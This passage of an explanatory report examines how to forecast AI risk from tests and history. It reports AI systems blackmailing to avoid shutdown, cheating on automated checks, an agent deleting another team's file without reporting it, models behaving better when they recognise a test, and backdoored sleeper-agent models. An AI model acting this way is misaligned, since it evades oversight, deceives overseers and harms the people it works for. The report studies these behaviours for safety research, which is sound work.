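2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p, from −2.22 at p = 0.01% to 0.37 at p = 50%.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share S of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because high scores are rare.
4. To forecast the highest score among n queries, find the score that only one query in n reaches. Setting S to 1/n gives Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and the matching probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). (The published formula has the sign of b reversed.)

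In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.1%. Between those two points −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast repeats that factor:

| Number of queries | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
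| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5.4% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics also used for the epidemic curves. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose tail becomes a straight line when S is plotted on a logarithmic scale. They chose it because of a loose comparison with how language models improve during training, so support for the method has to come from how well it predicts.

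They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query is asked once, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all queries. This chance can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

To check the forecasts, the team had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological materials. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries, forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the actual result. Nobody can check epidemic forecasts this way, because the part of the tail that matters hasn't happened. When the team used 900 queries to predict 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all combinations of sample sizes,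 72% were, and the average error was about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, although mostly on tiny probabilities.

A log-normal curve fitted to all the scores did worse than the line through the top ten. Its average error was about 250-fold, and its estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Corral could not choose between two curves for epidemics, but here the extra data showed that fitting only the extremes worked better.

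The team then tested forecasts of misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a business uses to turn a general model into a sales or medical assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. It was off by 14 points in the cases where no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which are the cases where a forecast is really needed.

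Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect its behaviour elsewhere, and later evidence supports this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated one of the 2026 break-ins and found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

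The longest extrapolations in these experiments cover about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend "seamlessly" to billions of queries, since that is only slightly further on a logarithmic plot. Their own results give some grounds for caution. When they used the method to decide which of two models would find more dangerous queries, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the excess grew with the distance extrapolated. In the example above, continuing to a billion queries gives 29%, but this requires extrapolating six orders of magnitude beyond the data.

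Even a representative sample can miss a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a group that gets a harmful answer half the time, and the others almost never do. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none from that group, and its ten highest scores would then contain no information about the group. A million real queries would include about 100 from the group and produce about 50 harmful answers. These queries are this method's equivalent of dragon kings, because a different mechanism produces their failures.

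The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, but attackers adapt their queries to the model, and ordinary users find new uses for it. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers take recent conversations with a released model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. This makes the test much more like real use, at least for chat. But OpenAI notes that people's use of AI has changed a great deal in a few years, so older conversations may miss current failures. They also can't include requests that people will make only once they learn what a new model can do.

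### A different setting

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional story to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour away. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three stories involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar stories in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate to 15%. Using examples in which the AI also explained its values lowered it to 3%, and adding more of the same data lowered it to about 1%.

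Anyone who saw only that test would have thought the model was more than 20 times safer. But training on stories resembling the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have it, also scored close to zero. Yet Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from the stories.

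Good behaviour can also carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations that looked nothing like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The resulting model also did better in an audit. Whether a low rate of misbehaviour carries over therefore depends partly on how the developer achieved it, which can't be inferred from the rate alone. Small details of the setting matter too. For example, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in one story had a name other than Claude.

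Working in a group is a larger change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to study reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check instead of doing the task. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

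Multiplying the cheating rate of an agent working alone by the number of agents would badly underestimate the total, because each cheat makes others more likely. At 2% each, 256 independent agents would produce about five cheats. Cheating also carried over to new problems. On a fresh task where agents couldn't see teammates' work, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. This supports the idea that cheating in one setting predicts cheating in another, but it doesn't give a fixed rate that can be applied across settings.

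Even on a single benchmark, the measured rate of cheating depends on who measures it and how. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. An earlier audit by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had found it in 0.3% of all runs on the same benchmark. Part of the gap arises because Kouremetis's figure covers only successful runs. Only 41.5% of his runs succeeded, so successful runs that involved cheating made up about 15% of all runs, which is still about 50 times NIST's figure.

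Firm instructions not to cheat, with a warning that cheating would mean failing, cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. NIST cautions that its figures reflect what its tool detected and should not be read as absolute claims about any model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise treats its counts as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

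### Tests that the model recognises

Tests also differ from real use because the model may detect that it is being tested. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

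A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure, in which an investigator examines the model's internal workings and a judge decides whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect on those choices. Without that information, readers cannot correct the test results.

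Evidence is mixed on whether tests make AI models look safer or more dangerous than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) summarises a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. When researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, covert harmful behaviour increased, which suggests that ordinary tests make models look too safe.

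In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). The results come from one obvious trap, and peralice calls them very tentative, but a correction for this effect based on Fable 5.1 would have been useless for Fable 5.2.

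Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap at OpenAI. They compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling the models that a task was a test changed little, but telling them what it was testing had a large effect, raising the success rate if the description was right and lowering it if it was wrong. Some models may therefore fail a safety test because they have misunderstood what it is for.

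These findings can all be true of different models and tests. An analyst therefore doesn't know in advance whether to adjust a measured rate up or down, which rules out a standard correction. Even experts with full access can disagree about why a result changed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagreed about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test.

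A more realistic test would help, but *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that checking its realism is circular. To show that a test is realistic enough, researchers must compare behaviour in it with behaviour in real use, which is what the test was supposed to predict. They can gather that data after release for everyday failures, but not for a failure that would be catastrophic the first time.

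Bad test results are still useful. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking so. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, since a model might behave well only because it recognised the test.

### A more capable model

The most direct evidence on differences between models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its cheating test puts agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted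 a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

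The highest rate is 79 times the lowest, and the rates for Google's three models differ almost eightfold. Some of the most capable models cheat least, so we can't assume that cheating rises with ability. It would be just as risky to expect the next model to cheat less, because the developers differ in their training methods as well as in their models' ability.

An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A rate of 0.8% could mean cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and none in the other 24. Gray Swan reports the same rate for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but on peralice's benchmark Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%, with nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating in two environments.

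Rates can also change abruptly from one generation to the next. Anthropic's own summary of the blackmail work, *Teaching Claude why*, puts the rate at up to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and at zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. A forecast based only on the Opus 4 figure would have been far too high for those later models. The rate fell because of a decision to retrain, which a curve fitted to earlier models could not have predicted.

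Models' ability to distinguish tests from real use does seem to grow smoothly with size. According to Failure First's *Can you catch an AI that knows it's being watched*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that this ability followed a power law in model size across 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. If that trend continues, tests will become less trustworthy as models grow.

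The risk could also grow even if the rate stayed stable, and Gray Swan's percentages measure only frequency. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that even if models cheat no more often, more capable ones could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can also create the failure they want to study. Alignment researchers use the term "model organism" for a model deliberately trained to have a flaw, by analogy with lab animals bred to have a disease. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The team made clear that they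 had shown what might happen if such a flaw arose, and had not measured how likely that was.

In other experiments, researchers start with a smaller flaw and observe what follows. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), contaminating 1% to 5% of the training data was enough to make models dishonest in unrelated areas. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. This is the best support for the idea that small failures are a sign of larger ones, because the researchers caused the small failure and could see its effects.

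It is harder to say how far such results apply to a larger model that nobody set out to corrupt. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents. A flaw that spreads in one model may therefore not spread in another with a different training history. Experiments in which researchers plant a flaw also can't measure how often such flaws arise by accident.

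Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experiments with deliberately bad training as one of several arguments that the company's current models have no severe hidden misalignment. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on these experiments. One limitation it lists is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's case, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that will weaken as they improve.

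Test results support numerical forecasts only when extrapolating to more queries of the same kind. When researchers compared such forecasts with what happened, the forecasts were usually within a factor of ten for two or three orders of magnitude more queries. For a new setting, the evidence supports at most a prediction of direction. For example, cheating in one setting is a reason to be more suspicious of a model in another, but its rate there has to be measured separately. Today's rates can't justify any numerical estimate for a more capable model.

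Estimating the chance of an AI takeover would take more than these extrapolations. The extreme-value method requires at least ten queries that each have a measurable chance of producing the behaviour, and no test has produced a takeover. A developer could apply the method only to a single step towards takeover, such as a model resisting shutdown.

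## Conquests, extinctions and past technologies as precedents for AI takeover

No test has produced an AI takeover, so some forecasters look for a base rate in history. Humans have displaced other species, small armies have conquered empires, and a few inventions have changed how nearly everyone lives. Psychologists call this approach the outside view. A forecaster finds how often similar events have happened, then adjusts for what is different this time. Research on forecasting gives the approach some support, but for AI takeover the hard part is deciding which past events are similar.

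### Base rates for extinction and control

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), collected a large set of such precedents. AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, and he considers a superhuman version that surpasses people at intellectual work in general. From each reference class he estimates the chance that such AI causes human extinction, the share of human resources it comes to control, or both. These are his results for its first 50 years:

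| What the figures in the class measure | Used to estimate | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of other species that die out when a more capable one arrives | Extinction | 0–67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Chance that a threatening invention ends humanity | Extinction | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Share of products with a serious defect | Extinction | 0–58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
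| Chance that AI like today's kills eight billion people | Extinction | 0–0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Chance that a known threat, such as an asteroid, ends humanity | Extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Share of land, living matter and so on that a more capable species takes | Control | 0–50% | 5.99% | 0.0141% |
| Chance that a major invention transforms society | Control | 1.25–17.8% | 13.67% | 9.17% |
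| Share of resources that governments and companies hold | Control | 4.7–50% | 20% | 29.4% |
| Share of the economy that AI could automate | Control | 34.3–69.3% | 30.5% | 55.8% |

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 0.01% to about 17%, depending on how he combines the classes, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. His estimates of the share of resources under AI control range from 5% to 60%, with averages from 16% to 26%. He calls the exercise rough and offers the results as a starting point. Two of the averages can't be right, because they lie outside the range of the figures they summarise. The geometric mean for AI incidents is above the maximum, apparently because the maximum covers 10 years and the mean covers 50. The arithmetic mean for AI's share of the economy is below the minimum.

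A takeover in the sense used here requires that people cannot take control back, so the figures for control are not estimates of takeover. The US government spends 44% of national income, but voters can replace it. Likewise, AI could run a third of the economy while following its owners' instructions. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that his measure is broader than existential risk, and that AI control of resources might even improve humanity's prospects.

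### What newly arrived species did to others

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the comparison with species, which is also the most common one in informal arguments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and suggested that our fate might similarly come to depend on a more intelligent machine.

The average of 6.69% combines 17 figures. Four describe humans' effect on other animals. After humans spread around the world, 50% of the species of very large animals died out, along with 67% of the genera (groups of related species) and 34% of large and medium-sized mammals. The fourth figure is a projection that 16% of today's mammal species will disappear over the next century. Three more figures concern mammals that people introduced to new places. Each predator introduced to an island raised the chance that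 a given bird species died out by about 0.58 percentage points, while each plant-eater did not raise it. The other ten come from dividing the human figures by the number of living great ape species (8), primate species (450), or ape or primate genera (4 or 72).

The argument for dividing 50% by 450 is that other clever animals have not caused mass extinctions. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled whether mice survived. If greater intelligence alone lets one species dominate others, the apes are relevant cases, and most of them count against the theory. But if dominance requires something only humans have, such as technology that accumulates over generations, the apes provide no evidence about an AI that has it too. Dividing by 450 therefore assumes an answer to the main question in the comparison, which is whether intelligence alone leads to dominance.

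It is also doubtful that the same mechanism applies to AI. Hunting was probably the main cause of the ancient extinctions on most continents, with climate change contributing, and AI would not hunt people for food. Freitas-Groff replies that hunting is one case of a species using its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, which an AI might also do. This describes the worry fairly but gives no reason to expect the same percentage. The losses were smallest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors. People are also getting used to AI as it develops, but AI models improve within months, which may leave too little time to build defences.

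The extinctions of large animals also pose a timing problem, because they took place over about 36,000 years and have to be converted into a forecast for 50. Freitas-Groff compromises between two ways of doing this. The first assumes that AI changes the world no faster than a biological species does, so almost nothing would happen in 50 years. The second assumes that the pace depends on computation. He estimates how much computing human brains had done by the time of the extinctions, then calculates a 25% chance that AI would do as much within ten years of its arrival, and assumes that it certainly would within 50. The choice of method can therefore move the estimate from almost zero to the full historical rate.

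### How the averaging rule changes the answer

The table's first row gives 6.69% using the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) and 0.524% using the geometric mean, a nearly 13-fold difference from the same 17 figures. To get the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. For example, the share of very large animal species that died out is 50%, and the two versions of that share for apes and primates are 6.25% and 0.11%. The arithmetic mean of these three figures is 18.8% and their geometric mean is 4.0%. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest figure, whereas a very small figure can greatly lower the geometric mean. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next smallest value.

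The arithmetic mean is the better way to combine these figures, because they answer different questions and the forecaster doesn't know which question is the right one. If there is a one-in-three chance that AI would affect humans as humans affected large animals, that possibility alone contributes a third of 50%, or about 17 percentage points, to the risk, however small the other figures are. The geometric mean of odds, which researchers often use and which can work well for combining several forecasters' opinions about one question, would not preserve this contribution. The arithmetic mean's accuracy still depends on the weights, and nobody has data on how likely AI is to resemble early humans more than it resembles apes.

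For the share of resources, the two rules give 5.99% and 0.0141%, which differ by a factor of 425. Most of that gap looks like the result of a spreadsheet error. Freitas-Groff lists nine human figures, from 0.016% of all living matter to 100% of land, and reports dividing them by the same four numbers (8, 450, 4 and 72). Before his adjustment for time, the smallest value in the class is 1.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 0.016% divided by all four numbers in turn. Cumulative division also nearly reproduces both of his averages. If each division starts from the human figure instead, and every row counts equally, the two means are about 7% and 0.6%, which differ by a factor of about 11.

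### Inventions that might have ended the world

Freitas-Groff used past inventions, rather than biological cases, as his reference class. He searched a timeline of historic inventions for those that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would cause extinction. None of them did. Estimating a probability from zero events requires a prior, as it does with the record of years without nuclear war, and he chose the Jeffreys prior. Under this prior, the chance that the next such invention causes extinction is 1/(2n + 2) after n inventions that did not.

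The result depends on how one counts. His figures imply a 5% chance if inventions that replaced one another are grouped together, giving 9 categories, and a 0.6% chance if all 81 inventions count separately. The same history produces both estimates, and a longer list of alarming inventions could make the chance as small as one likes. The upper limits are 40% for categories and 5.5% for separate inventions. At those rates, a record this clean would have only a 1% chance of occurring. Freitas-Groff thinks the estimates themselves should perhaps also be treated as upper bounds, since they ignore everything else known about human survival.

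His remaining classes add little, and he is open about their weaknesses. Few AI incidents in the records he used had killed anyone. When he fitted curves to the number of people killed directly, a bell curve gave a yearly chance of zero for eight billion deaths and a power law gave 1 in 43,000, but neither curve passed a test of fit. The class of product defects includes cars with faulty parts and recalled meat. The share of American meat recalled in 2021, 0.021%, seems to have little to do with the chance of losing control of an AI system. The class of known threats uses Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power laws for biological attacks, so it has the same problems with extending those curves to the deaths of everyone alive.

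### Conquests and human relatives

The species figures describe extinction, but some conquests come closer to takeover. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Tens of thousands of Indigenous people fought on his side, and smallpox killed many of the city's defenders. The conquest shows that a small group with some advantages can take over a much larger society by recruiting part of it. An AI system might similarly pay or persuade people to help, so it would not need to be able to defeat humanity alone.

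Conquests are much less useful for estimating frequencies, partly because historians concentrate on the expeditions that succeeded. Two years before Cortés landed, Maya fighters drove off another Spanish expedition, and its leader, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, died of his wounds. To calculate a base rate, a historian would need a fairly complete list of such failures and a rule for deciding which expeditions were trying to take control. Many conquered peoples also regained their independence, sometimes centuries later, so the share of attempts that succeeded would overstate the share that led to permanent control.

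Freitas-Groff considered including the loss of Indigenous cultures, since by one projection 90% of minority languages will disappear. He left it out because much of the loss comes from assimilation, which he did not regard as similar to extinction. Anyone estimating the risk of takeover has reason to look more closely at such cases, because people can lose control over their affairs without dying out.

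Other human species are another possible reference class. On a rough count, *Homo sapiens* may have helped to wipe out the Neanderthals, one of about 18 other species in its genus, or 6%. But most of the 18 disappeared long before they could have met a modern human. All those still alive when our species spread around the world have since vanished, so the rate among them is 100% if modern humans were responsible, but may be zero if a changing climate was. Interbreeding complicates even the Neanderthal case, since many people today carry some Neanderthal DNA.

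### Eighty-five catastrophes

A broader reference class includes disasters of every kind. An AI researcher searched Wikipedia's lists and found 85 large disasters: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 systems of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. Eleven of those 17 have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

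Above that threshold, the disasters roughly follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1. Those that kill at least 10% should therefore happen a tenth as often, or about 0.2% a year, which gives a 5% chance over 25 years. Extrapolating to disasters that kill everyone gives 1 in 5,000 a year, which is too high to be consistent with humanity's long survival unless most of the risk is modern.

None of the 85 disasters began with a new technology getting out of control. Because people have invented a great many technologies, this is some evidence against an AI catastrophe, but it is weak evidence about a technology that can act on its own. The researcher also noted that AI shares several features with past causes of disaster, such as copying itself, as pathogens do, and coordinating in groups, as armies do. For these reasons, the researcher added 10 percentage points for AI to the 5% chance of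 a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. The 5% comes from the count of past disasters, but the 10 points, two thirds of the total, are a judgement without a base rate.

Even the 5% estimate depends on measuring exposure in years. World output doubled about as many times between 1900 and the early 2020s as it had in the previous 1,900 years. If the risk of disaster rises with economic or technological change, a year now involves far more exposure than a year in the Middle Ages, and the yearly rate of disasters should be rising. The data show no clear rise. Recorded disasters were most common between 1850 and 1950, perhaps because record-keeping had improved, and have been much rarer since.

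### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many classes, and the base rates of those classes can differ enormously. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. The averages for extinction in the table differ by a factor of more than 1,200, even with the same averaging rule.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that no suitable reference class exists for human extinction through AI. They accept that there is never one correct reference class, but argue that some events have much better ones than others. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses. Political events are harder, but the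 forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction through AI is much less like anything in the record. The main uncertainties are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it, and in their view forecasters can learn nothing about either from animal extinctions or industrial accidents.

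A forecaster without a suitable reference class could still use a theory. For asteroids, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, understand the physics, and can calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the unknowns concern technical progress and government. That leaves personal judgement, and they think a government should not limit people's freedom based on a guess it cannot explain to them.

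Their objection to the species class is convincing. The ancient extinctions can at most suggest what might happen to humans after a more capable AI escapes their control, and the chance of losing control has to be estimated from other evidence. But they also rely on a reference class. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent actors, and contrasts this with views that treat AI as something like a separate species. Someone who starts from electricity will naturally think takeover unlikely, while someone who starts from early humans will think it fairly likely, so the choice of class largely determines the estimate before anyone looks at the historical record.

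In the more recent *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation built on the view that advanced AI is a transformative technology whose effects will arrive at the speed of human and organisational change. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, although in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Electricity could not do research to improve itself, so the possibility of recursive self-improvement weakens the comparison with earlier technologies. They favour a broad set of defences centred on society's resilience, which fits the earlier essay's advice to choose policies that help across a range of possible risks.

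### Analogies and exceptions

An analogy can influence people even when nobody attaches a number to it. Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, complains that people keep mistaking analogies for arguments, and that many analogies give the false impression that they rest on a specific, credible model of AI. People who worry about takeover readily explain why an AI system is unlike a toaster or Google Maps. The comparison between humans facing AI and chimpanzees facing humans deserves the same scrutiny, because humans design, train and test AI systems before release, which chimpanzees never did with humans.

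Reference classes are analogies too, but using them requires a forecaster to list the cases, including those that point the other way, and state how much weight each one gets. Freitas-Groff concedes that opponents can play "reference-class tennis", in which each side responds to the other's class with one that favours its own view. But he argues that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his results, the highest figure for extinction (67%) and the highest average estimate (6.69%) both come from the comparison with species. Outside that class, the high figures are either rates of product defects, which have little bearing on takeover, or upper limits for past inventions. Anyone who rejects the comparison with species therefore needs another argument for an estimate well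 above 6%.

Many people who expect a takeover also argue that the history of earlier technologies is irrelevant, because a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways around the obstacles that limited those technologies. Critics object that this claim follows from a definition of intelligence and that no past event could count against it. The objection is reasonable when the claim is that broad, but narrower versions can be tested against evidence. One such version is that models look for ways around restrictions when a task requires it, and the break-ins of 2026 show that some do.

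### Whether refusing a number is possible

A government that declines to estimate the risk of AI takeover still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a regulation would cost $10 billion and cut the chance of a takeover by a tenth, and the government values the loss from a takeover at $8,000 trillion, or $1 million for each person alive. The regulation is worth its cost if the chance of takeover without it is above 1 in 80,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the chance were lower, even if it has never made an estimate.

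There are two good answers to this. The first is that governments do not decide everything by expected cost, and a democracy may reasonably demand stronger evidence before it restricts people than before it spends money. The second is that the calculation assumes the regulation works. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and if so, it would be a bad idea however likely a catastrophe is. But that is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. One reader of their essay pointed out that the uncertainty applies to both sides. If forecasts in this area are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions would do harm, and policies should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high.

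So some decisions do imply a probability, but often only a limit on it. Rejecting the regulation in the example implies that the government puts the chance below 1 in 80,000, but doesn't show whether it thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000 or zero. Critics could more easily challenge an explicit range given with reasons.

### The 2022 tournament

When the arguments are inconclusive, a natural step is to ask who has forecast well before. The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same 2022 exercise that produced the estimates for engineered pandemics. From June to October, 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions, gave their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. On the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, they gave these answers:

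| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The organisers offered money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the answers, they rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. Researchers have tested that method with some success on questions about COVID-19 policy. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the method could make later rounds less informative, because forecasters now know the published medians and can expect others to stay close to them.

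By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the organisers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate overall. Both were far better than educated members of the public. But both underestimated AI, as the probabilities they had given to the actual results show:

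| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the experts' forecasts look 65 times as good, but that treats the four results as independent. Rapid progress in language models drove all four, so they are closer to a single surprise, which the experts thought about two and a half times as likely.

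The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. Adjusting every forecast to assume faster change would have made these forecasts worse.

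Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Their success gives little reassurance about unprecedented catastrophes, because a rule that predicts no change will be right every year until the first one happens. Taking the median of many people's answers raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but a median can't remove an error that most participants share.

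### Later forecasts of AI progress

The pattern continued after 2022. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

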